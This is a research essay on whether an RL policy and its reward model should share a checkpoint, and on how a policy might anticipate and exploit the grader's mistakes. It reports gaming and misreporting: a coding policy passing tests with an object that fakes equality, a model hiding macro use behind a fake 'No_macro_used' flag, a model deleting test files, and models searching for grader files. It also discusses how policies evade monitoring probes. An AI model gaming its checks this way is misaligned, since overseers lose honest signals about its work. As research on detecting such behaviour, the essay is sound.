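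Because the policy and the grader started from the same checkpoint, the policy can use its own first judgment to estimate the grader's. But this estimate predicts that the grader will miss a flaw only when the policy's first judgment misses it too. To exploit the flaw knowingly, the policy needs a second, better judgment that detects it, and the extra knowledge for that has to come from something other than the shared checkpoint.

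Let $F$ mean that the policy represents a flaw, $M$ that the grader misses it, and $\hat M$ that the policy predicts the miss. The share of flaws open to knowing exploitation is

$$P(F)\;P(M \mid F)\;P(\hat M \mid F, M).$$

Starting both models from the same checkpoint should lower the middle term and raise the last one, so the net effect could be positive or negative. The made-up numbers below show how.

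| Grader | Missed, out of 100 flaws the policy represents | Share of misses the policy predicts | Flaws it could exploit knowingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the policy | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Same checkpoint, equal knowledge | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Same checkpoint, policy reasons first | 25 | 80% | 20 |

### How the two models' knowledge comes apart

Several things can give the policy knowledge that its grader lacks, even if both began with the same weights.

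Reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy, while the grader usually stays frozen. A policy that trains on programming problems may therefore get better at finding bugs while the grader doesn't. The same training also makes the policy's first judgment a worse guide to the grader's, because the policy's weights have changed since the two models shared a checkpoint.

In Chinese-language experiments, Zheng and colleagues saw a policy exploit a grader built from the same pretrained checkpoint, OpenChineseLLaMA. The policy had also undergone supervised fine-tuning on a million instruction examples. With ordinary PPO, it found patterns that earned unusually high scores, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged its behavior to be better. Its responses grew longer and eventually stopped resembling the grader's training text. The grader had already shown a bias toward length. In the test pairs where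 its scores differed most from human judgments, it had scored the longer response higher, even though that response tended to contain invented facts. The shared checkpoint didn't prevent exploitation here, but ordinary reinforcement of long answers could explain the exploitation without any foresight by the policy.

Reward-model training can also make the grader lose knowledge, or leave it with knowledge that doesn't affect its scores. In an English example from the same paper, a user asks for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry. The reward model scored a response that described kleicha as a kind of porridge above one that requested more information. The underlying language model may or may not have encoded what kleicha is. If it did, a policy from that checkpoint could recognize the error even though the grader's scoring head had learned to favor a direct answer. Zheng and colleagues also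 kept training the reward model to predict the text of preferred responses. This might preserve some of its general knowledge, although they did it to make the model imitate good answers.

A developer might use less compute by choosing a smaller grader, as Ouyang and colleagues did for their largest policy. The larger policy probably detects flaws that the smaller grader can't, but without a shared checkpoint, the policy's first judgment is a less reliable estimate of the grader's.

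Reasoning could let a policy catch errors that its reward model misses, even if the two had identical weights. A standard reward model reads a response once and produces a score, whereas a policy may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Suppose a policy overlooks a sign error in a proof at first and finds it only after checking each line. Because it missed the error at first, it has reason to expect that a grader reading the proof once will miss it too. The policy's advantage would shrink if the grader also reasoned before scoring.

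### What the critic passes to the policy

Stiennon et al. and Zheng et al. both started PPO's critic from the reward model's weights, so it began with many of the grader's errors. Further training doesn't remove these errors, because the critic learns to predict the grader's score.

When the critic is a separate network, none of its weights or activations reach the policy. It affects the policy only through the advantage assigned to each token. Zheng and colleagues build the advantage from the temporal-difference error,

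$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l},$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction after the text so far, $r_t$ is the reward at that step, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much the advantage relies on the critic's later predictions.

If the policy adds an invented citation and the critic's prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.8, then $\delta_t$ is 0.5, assuming $\gamma = 1$ and no reward until the end. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage equals $\delta_t$, so PPO makes the citation more likely. At $\lambda = 1$, the later predictions cancel, and the advantage is the final score minus 0.3.

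A critic that starts from the reward model can therefore help the algorithm reinforce the exact words that cause the grader's error. This could speed up exploitation, but it doesn't give the policy a representation that the citation is false or that the grader is wrong.

When the critic is instead an extra head on the policy, training it changes layers that the policy also uses, and those layers may come to encode the expected score. The policy would then have some of the information it needs to anticipate the grader's mistakes, but it would still have to represent the grader's flaw and combine that with the expected score. GRPO has no critic, so the policy can't learn the expected score this way.

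### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested what one set of weights can do in different roles. They fine-tuned language models to write summaries about a given topic, judge whether a summary contained a flaw, and write critiques describing flaws. Because they trained each model on all these tasks together, they expected that any mistake it could recognize in one role, it could also recognize in the others.

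To put the roles on one scale, the researchers sampled two answers from a model and chose between them in different ways. One method used the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to have a flaw. In another, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and people judged how serious the criticism was. The researchers then measured how much better the chosen answer was than a random one. If there are no ties, a perfect choice between two answers beats a random answer 75% of the time.

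Choosing among answers by the model's own estimate of their flaws was consistently better than choosing at random, except on tasks the model couldn't do at all. The models therefore wrote answers that the same weights could mark down when prompted to judge them. This supports the idea that a grader with the policy's knowledge can catch many of the policy's errors, but it doesn't establish that a model represents the flaw while it is writing.

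On summaries and logic puzzles, choosing answers by the flaw estimate gave better results than choosing them by the critiques, which suggests that the models detected problems they didn't put into words. On summaries, this gap stayed about the same as models became more capable. On addition and reading comprehension, choosing by the critiques gave better results.

A grader that has to describe a flaw before penalizing it could thus miss one that an identical policy detects. But Saunders and colleagues offer another explanation for the gap on summaries, which is that the model might recognize the style of a labeler whose answers often contain flaws and mark an answer down without finding one. The measure of quality was also imperfect, since people found about 50% more flaws when a model helped them. Because all the models learned by imitation, the experiment can't show what a policy does with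 an undetected flaw when a high score depends on it.

### Predicting oneself and predicting a relative

A policy that estimates its grader's judgment from its own must be able to predict its own behavior. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this ability in *Looking Inward* by fine-tuning models on questions about what they would do. For example, a model had to give the second character of its answer to a prompt without producing the answer. They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first one and compared the two on new tasks.

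Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its answer internally and then works out the property it was asked about. If so, a policy might simulate its own answer to "Is this response good?" and use it to forecast the grader's judgment. This would work best when the grader is a prompted copy of the policy. A trained reward model is less similar because it has a scoring head that the policy lacks, and preference training has changed the layers below.

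Other results from the same paper make the forecast look less useful. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy. An outsider can evidently predict some weaknesses as well as the model itself can, and an unrelated policy could probably also learn that graders give long answers higher scores. The models also failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. A policy would therefore have trouble predicting the score of a long response before writing it, though it could still judge the response once drafted.

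In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behavior. Its predictions of its own behavior then matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. A frozen grader is closer to the policy's old weights, so if the policy's predictions about itself follow its current weights, they should match the grader less well as training continues.

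Later work disputes how much of this is introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two have different training data and tendencies. It therefore compared models with nearly identical knowledge. The models' stated judgments, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, predicted their own probabilities no better than they predicted other models' probabilities. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

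If a model can predict a close relative as well as it predicts itself, that counts against introspection. But it also suggests that a policy might predict a grader trained from the same checkpoint about as well as it predicts itself. Both predictions could still be poor.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a different objection, using a study in which researchers trained models to weigh the features of a choice in arbitrary ways. The models' reports correlated at about 0.5 with the weights they actually used, while reports from models without this training were almost unrelated to the weights. The trained models may have been observing their own decision process, or fine-tuning may have stored a fact about their preferences that they could look up. The difference matters for theories of introspection but much less for a grader's security, because a stored fact such as "models like me overlook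 unit errors" would help a policy as much as a simulation would.

No published experiment appears to test directly whether a policy can predict the errors of a reward model trained from the same checkpoint. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had suitable models for such a test, since its policy and reward models all started from Llama-3-instruct-8B. But it studied how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the performance a policy loses by optimizing against that model, and found that this loss could differ considerably between policies trained on similarly accurate reward models. It did not measure whether the policy could tell which responses its reward model would overrate.

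### Policies that learn what a test will accept

The closest evidence for anticipation comes from an experiment whose grader was a set of tests rather than a language model. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete set, and the policy could also exploit the tests in three ways. In one exploit, the program returns an object that evaluates as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. The researchers measured true quality with a complete set of tests not used in training.

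Late in training, the policy's solutions passed the incomplete tests 86% of the time and the complete tests 12% of the time. At regular checkpoints, the researchers showed the policy a fixed set of solutions, without any test results, and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two AI judges rated the answers for evidence of each kind of knowledge.

At step 40, the policy treated 82% of the fixed set of cheating solutions as correct in its reasoning. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and described 74% as wrong. In one example from step 140, the policy wrote that its object fakes equality without sorting the list and added, "The tests will still accept it". This fits the definition of anticipation because the policy identified the flaw and predicted that the grader would miss it.

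It is less clear whether the foresight came before the exploitation. By the researchers' thresholds, the policy could assess correctness at about step 27, predict the test results at 47 and explain how to exploit the tests at 103. It did not cheat frequently until about step 164. But in the same example, it had already used the trick at step 40 and described it as a valid solution. The policy may have found the trick by chance, been rewarded for it, and only later come to represent it as cheating.

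Beigi and colleagues also looked for this knowledge in the policy's activations from just before it began its answer. For each kind, they averaged the activations on prompts that led to highly rated answers and subtracted the average for prompts that led to low-rated ones. The resulting direction for predicting the tests' verdict separated high from low ratings with a score of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

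Removing the directions for all three kinds of knowledge cut cheating by 26 percentage points and barely changed coding accuracy when no evaluator was involved. It also reduced the number of partly correct solutions that passed the incomplete tests and increased the number of ordinary failures. The directions therefore seem to help the policy pass the tests whether or not it cheats.

When the researchers switched to the complete tests, cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the policy could still explain the exploits almost as often as before. After they restored the faulty tests, the policy took 22 steps to start cheating frequently again, compared with 164 the first time. Correcting a grader late in training may therefore stop an exploit without removing the policy's knowledge of it.

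This policy's grader was a set of tests, which has no checkpoint, so the policy learned to anticipate its grader without a shared starting point. The experiment can't show whether it would have learned faster with a grader built from its own weights. Tests also follow fixed rules that a programmer could work out, whereas a reward model's errors may not follow any rule that a policy could state.

Reading such knowledge from activations can also be unreliable. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used probes, small classifiers trained on the policy's activations, to detect reward hacking during training. Simple probes were highly sensitive to response length, and the policy easily evaded them as its responses grew longer. The final design used an attention layer to select the relevant parts of a response. Even when a probe detects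 hacking, it doesn't show whether the policy anticipated the grader's mistake.

### Models that reason about being graded

Developers have found possible signs of anticipation in much larger models. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a training task that prohibited macros. The model used macros anyway and defined an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. Anthropic examined the episode with an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The verbalizer's descriptions included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", although Mythos Preview wrote nothing about a grader.

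In another episode, Claude deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files. For about 10% of the tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading. A different method of reading activations found signs of deliberate rule-breaking but none of reasoning about a grader, an absence Anthropic attributes to the method's limits. Anthropic calls such cases rare and did not test whether the hidden reasoning affected what Claude did. The verbalizer's descriptions could also be wrong.

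Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of the models reasoning about being graded, and some of this reasoning did not appear in their written text. Their awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in deployment settings.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report a similar trend in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog. Metagaming, which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario a model has been given, increased in OpenAI's o3 and newer models during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. However, a model might reason about a grader to find out what the user wants rather than to predict the grader's mistakes.

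This behavior is close to what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith called training-gaming in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A training-gaming model understands how its developer trains it and uses that understanding to aim for reward. Carlsmith reserves "scheming" for models that do this as part of a plan to gain power later.

A model that games its training would need less trial and error if its grader started from the same checkpoint. To find out what an unfamiliar grader misses, a policy may have to submit flawed responses, and each one the grader catches gets a low score that makes similar attempts less likely. A policy that shares the grader's starting checkpoint could instead use its own first impression of a response to predict what the grader will miss.

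The policy would still need to know that the grader came from its own checkpoint, and it can't be sure of this from its weights alone, because the developer might use another company's model, a panel of judges or a program. Even if it guessed correctly, the policy would have to allow for the grader's prompt or preference data, which it may never have seen, and for its own changes since the two models separated. A scheming model would also need a lasting goal that a high score would serve, and sharing a checkpoint with the grader doesn't give it one.

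A model's motives are hard to establish from its reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models, including some from the o3 line, seek reward. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a model's reasoning often moves between several theories of what the evaluation rewards, so the researchers could rarely say with confidence that recognizing a test had caused the model's choice. When o3-line models could run commands, they often considered searching for files related to the grader, and sometimes did so. A model that finds the grader's code has little need to predict the grader's verdicts from the checkpoint they share.

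## Should the grader come from the same lineage as the policy?

In the most direct comparison so far, a policy improved more when its grader came from its own lineage, even though graders from other lineages were more accurate on a benchmark. But a related grader is also more likely to miss errors it and the policy both inherited. A developer can ease this tradeoff by training the policy with a related grader and checking the result with an unrelated one.

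### Giving the grader the policy's knowledge

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of chat models, gives the usual argument for a shared lineage. Meta started its reward models from chat-model checkpoints so that both would have the knowledge gained in pretraining. This was meant to prevent an "information mismatch" between the two, which could lead the reward model to favor hallucinations, or invented facts.

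A mismatch in knowledge between the grader and the policy could encourage made-up answers in either direction. A grader that has less knowledge than the policy can't distinguish a real court case from an invented one. If the grader has more knowledge, it may reward an obscure fact that the policy only guessed. The policy can't distinguish this guess from its others, so it may learn to guess confidently. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) offers only indirect support, because it tested a related idea using imitation instead of a reward model. It found that models fine-tuned on text from larger models gave more wrong answers to new questions.

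*Llama 2* offers no experiment supporting its choice of starting checkpoint. Malik and colleagues provide better evidence for the premise that a reward model inherits knowledge from its starting checkpoint. They trained reward models from several checkpoints on the same preference data and had each pick the correct answer out of four to math questions. A reward model that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for one that started from Tulu 3 8B SFT. Even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 69.9%.

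However, this result doesn't support choosing a grader from the policy's own lineage. Someone training a Tulu policy to do math might prefer the Qwen grader. A shared checkpoint also can't help with facts the policy gets wrong, because the grader starts with the same errors.

### Graders from another branch

Malik and colleagues also tested how lineage affects training. They used PPO to train the same policy with each of 17 reward models. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which descends from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged each trained policy's scores on nine benchmarks, where the policy had averaged 54.1 before PPO. Separately, they had each reward model pick the best of 16 responses from the original policy on seven benchmarks, so the last two columns below are not on the same scale.

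| Starting checkpoint and data of the reward model | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Tulu, other prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Tulu, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |

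Some of these reward models had the same training data and settings and differed only in their starting checkpoint. With Tulu's preference data alone, the policy scored 59.5 and 60.3 using two Tulu-based reward models and 56.4 using the Llama-based one. With Skywork's dataset added, it scored 60.4 using the Tulu-based reward model and 54.5 and 55.8 using two Llama-based ones. Starting the reward model from Llama instead of Tulu therefore lowered the policy's score by about 3 to 6 points.

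The mismatch in prompts had a smaller effect. The two Tulu-based graders in the second row trained only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs. Tulu's preference data also includes responses from the policy itself, so training without it gave these two graders less exposure to the policy's writing as well as to its prompts.

The grader didn't need to start from exactly the same checkpoint as the policy. Two of the nine graders in the top row started from a later Tulu model, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, and they scored 59.8 and 59.9, about the same as the rest.

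The finding about lineage is based on three graders, all from one checkpoint, and a single policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models also descend from the same pretrained model, so the experiment compared two branches of post-training and didn't test a grader with different pretraining. Malik and colleagues used only graders with the policy's tokenizer, because mixing tokenizers complicates implementing PPO.

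The benchmarks measured ability, not reward hacking. With the Llama-based graders, the policy ended slightly above where it started, which looks more like weak learning than a collapse. Hacking could still have played a part, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide a decline later in training.

The Llama-based graders were the best at choosing among 16 responses from the untrained policy. They could evidently rank that policy's responses well, so their poor results in PPO need another explanation.

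### Why the best grader depends on the policy

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a grader can rank responses perfectly and still train a policy very slowly. What matters is how much its scores vary over the responses that this policy is likely to write. They call this the reward variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

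where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from the policy $\pi$. If the grader gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, the training signal is close to zero. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to $\operatorname{Var}^{-1/3}$, using the variance at the start of training. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time.

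The same grader can produce high variance in scores for one policy and almost none for another. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to response B and 0 to everything else. If a policy writes B half the time, the variance is 0.25. If another policy writes B once in 10,000 responses, the variance is about 0.0001. A second grader that rewards only response C could produce the opposite pattern. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within a group, which would correct for compressed scores but can't help here, because a group of eight responses from the second policy has less than a 0.1% chance of containing B.

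In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They built five reward models from the policy's own fine-tuned checkpoint and varied how much of the preference data consisted of the policy's own responses. A separate gold reward model supplied the labels.

| Prompts with comparisons of the policy's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
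|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |

They also trained the policy on a version of the gold reward that kept its rankings but moved its scores closer together, lowering the variance to 0.111. This grader was perfectly accurate by definition, but the policy improved more slowly with it than with the less accurate graders. Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in gold reward after one pass through the data, and a measure combining variance with accuracy correlated at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of graders.

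All five reward models started from the same checkpoint as the policy, yet the variance doubled depending on the choice of data, so a shared lineage doesn't guarantee a useful training signal. High variance can also fail to produce a good result. In a second experiment with public reward models, one built on Gemma had the highest variance for every policy and raised the training score the most, but it was too inaccurate for the gold reward to rise as much. Which reward model raised the gold reward the most depended on the policy. These reward models also differed in size and quality, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of lineage.

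Low reward variance might explain why the Llama-based graders ranked Tulu's responses well but trained the policy poorly. Malik and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied, but they repeated the runs with a KL coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, which changes the optimal policy in the same way as multiplying every score by 1.54. The gap remained, so a slight compression of the scores can't be the whole explanation.

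In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) also argue for judging the policy and reward model as a pair. They built ten policies and ten reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using different amounts of data from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, and ran RLHF on every pairing. Improving either model made the trained policies better at first, but beyond a certain quality it stopped helping.

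To find out why, the researchers compared two of the policies on 1,000 prompts. Their best reward model disagreed with human annotators on about 40% of the response pairs (the paper's abstract gives 35%), where guessing would produce 50%. Starting from the same base model as the policy didn't make the reward model a reliable judge of it. But some of the disagreement is probably noise in the human choices. The InstructGPT labelers disagreed with one another about 27% of the time.

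Lu and colleagues propose a score, SEAM, for how badly a reward model and policy fit together on a prompt. It starts from a set of responses that the reward model misjudges and adds up

$$\sum_i \pi(y_i \mid x)\,\epsilon(y_i),$$

where $\pi(y_i \mid x)$ is the policy's probability of writing the response and $\epsilon(y_i)$ is the size of the error. An error of half a point on a response the policy writes 10% of the time contributes 0.05. An error of 2 points on a response it writes 0.1% of the time contributes only 0.002. In practice, they collect misjudged responses by borrowing answers to similar questions, asking GPT-4 for worse answers or attacking the reward model directly, and they adjust the probabilities for length.

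Filtering out poorly matched prompts with this score improved RLHF results by 4.5%. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) similarly uses how often an AI judge accepts a flaw and how often the starting policy produces it to predict which flaws a policy will exploit. Neither method requires the policy and the grader to be related.

### Letting the grader read the policy's activations

A grader might be able to access the policy's knowledge without sharing its lineage. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a reward model that takes the policy's internal activations as input along with its text.

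For each response, R2M gives the reward model the activations from the policy's last layer. The reward model processes the response as usual and condenses it into one vector. An added attention layer uses that vector to extract relevant information from the policy's activations, and R2M blends the result with the original vector before computing the score. The weight on the policy's activations starts at zero and gradually rises to 30 or 40%.

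After every policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats them as a new preference pair. It trains the attention layer and the scoring head on these pairs, with an extra loss term that spreads out the scores within a group. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, so the updates take little compute.

Huang and colleagues used one Llama-based reward model to train a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen policy with 3 billion. They trained both with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. The results below are adjusted for length and come from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark on which an AI judge compares responses.

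| Grader | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.9% | 15.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 28.4% | 21.9% |
| Reward model with only its scoring head updated | 31.0% | 23.2% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 24.8% |

Replacing the activations with random noise lowered the Llama result from 34.5% to 25.4%, so R2M seems to draw useful information from the policy. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy.

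R2M isn't designed to correct errors that the policy and grader share, because its new preference labels come from its own scores. If the grader gives the highest score to a response with an invented citation, the next update trains it to prefer that response even more. The policy's activations might indicate that the citation is false, but no label trains the grader to lower its score. Huang and colleagues found that activations on hacked responses differed from those on normal ones. The average similarity was 0.45 between the two groups, compared with 0.67 and 0.75 within them. That gap could simply reflect differences in the text, such as the repeated apologies in one of their examples.

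### What an unrelated grader offers

The main argument for a grader from a different lineage is that it might penalize flaws that the policy and a related grader would both overlook. Goel and colleagues' results with dissimilar supervisors give this some indirect support.

Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models tended to rank responses from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. This preference was slight, but it remained when they separated the reward models by training data. The result is a reason to be wary of related graders, and it is more direct evidence of self-preference in trained reward models than the word-frequency results.

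A grader's preference for writing that resembles its base model's may matter more for evaluation than for training. If the grader raised the score of every policy response by the same amount, GRPO's advantages would not change, but the policy would score too high in a comparison with another company's model. The preference would affect training only if some of the policy's responses resembled the base model's writing more than others did.

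Judges sometimes show little favoritism toward models from their own family. *BAITBENCH* (2026) had Claude and GPT models judge whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks. Judging agents from their own family shifted verdicts by only 0.8 percentage points for Claude and 2.5 for GPT, and both uncertainty intervals included zero. Judges may find it easier to agree on whether an agent took a planted shortcut than on which of two essays is better.

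There is less evidence from training. In the R2M experiments, training with the frozen Llama-based reward model raised the Qwen policy's win rate by 6.4 points and the Llama policy's by 5.5. A grader from another family can therefore train a policy effectively, though the Tulu results might suggest otherwise. However, the Qwen policy's responses grew 43% longer and the Llama policy's 15%, which could mean that the Qwen policy exploited the grader more. The two policies also differed in size and learning rate, so the cause is uncertain.

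*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) describes a Qwen policy trained with a Qwen judge. The researchers worried that the policy might learn Qwen's stylistic preferences instead of good caregiving. They evaluated the policy with Claude and had a DeepSeek model rescore its responses to see whether the DeepSeek and Qwen scores agreed. Agreement would be reassuring about the finished policy, but it couldn't show what the policy would have learned from a DeepSeek judge, which would take a second training run.

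### Practical arrangements

A developer doesn't have to rely on one grader for everything. The main options catch different errors.

| Arrangement | Shared errors it can catch | Errors it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related grader, unrelated evaluator kept out of training | Errors peculiar to the policy's lineage | Errors common to both families | Scoring a sample of responses twice |
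| Panel of graders from several families | Errors that only some members make | Errors that most members make | Running every grader on every response |
| Checks by a program | Any error the program tests for, whatever the lineage | Anything outside the tests | Writing reliable tests, where that is possible |
| Grader retrained on the policy's new responses | Errors that appear as the policy changes | Errors that the labelers also make | Fresh labels throughout training |

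An unrelated evaluator takes little compute because it doesn't have to score every response. In the R2M dialogue runs, the policy wrote about 51,000 responses, and the researchers monitored it by sampling an extra 128 responses every five steps. An outside evaluator could score a sample of that size with about 5% of the compute needed to grade the whole run with the same model. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, PaLM-2 detected more hacking than an evaluator from the graders' own model family, which supports using an unrelated evaluator. When the evaluator detects a problem, the developer still has to stop the run or fix the grader. If the developer keeps choosing whichever checkpoint the evaluator scores highest, the evaluator's errors will also begin to influence the result.

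Even a closely related evaluator can catch some errors. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training judge had a known bias, such as favoring responses that praise themselves, and a second judge without that bias measured the results. Both judges used Qwen3.5-27B. In most settings, the second judge's score eventually stalled or fell while the training score kept climbing. The comparison revealed the problem because only the training judge had the bias, but a mistake in the weights of Qwen3.5-27B would have affected both judges.

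Using a panel of graders from different lineages during training can stop the policy from learning an error in the first place. The evidence for this is modest. Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models did better than those with shared pretraining, but Kohli's nine judges from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent ones. Razin and colleagues point out that a panel may also help because it is less likely than a single grader to give all of a policy's responses nearly the same score. But if graders from outside the policy's lineage generally train it less well, adding them could weaken the training signal.

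**Programs that check answers** don't inherit errors from pretraining, and they can be useful for auditing a learned grader, as *SeekJudge* (2026) shows. It used three different reward models to train agents to operate a computer, and checked every attempt with a rule-based test. With one reward model, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points by the reward model's scoring but only 5.1 by the test's, so the test didn't confirm 25 points of the gain. With the other two, it didn't confirm 4.2 and 2.9 points. Programs can also have gaps. Beigi and colleagues' policy exploited an incomplete set of tests, and no program can check whether advice is kind or an essay is persuasive.

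**Retraining the grader** deals with the policy's drift away from the responses the grader learned to judge. *Llama 2* describes collecting human comparisons every week, more than 1.4 million in total, and training five successive versions of the chat model. It reports that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it doesn't see responses from the latest policy. The Pythia experiment supports this, since adding the policy's own responses to the preference data raised both accuracy on those responses and reward variance. But using only the policy's responses cut accuracy on other text from 76.2% to 63.0%. A mixture with 75% policy responses kept most of the gain and lost only three points of accuracy on other text. The new labels also have to come from people or from a model without the grader's errors, because a model from the grader's lineage would probably repeat those errors.
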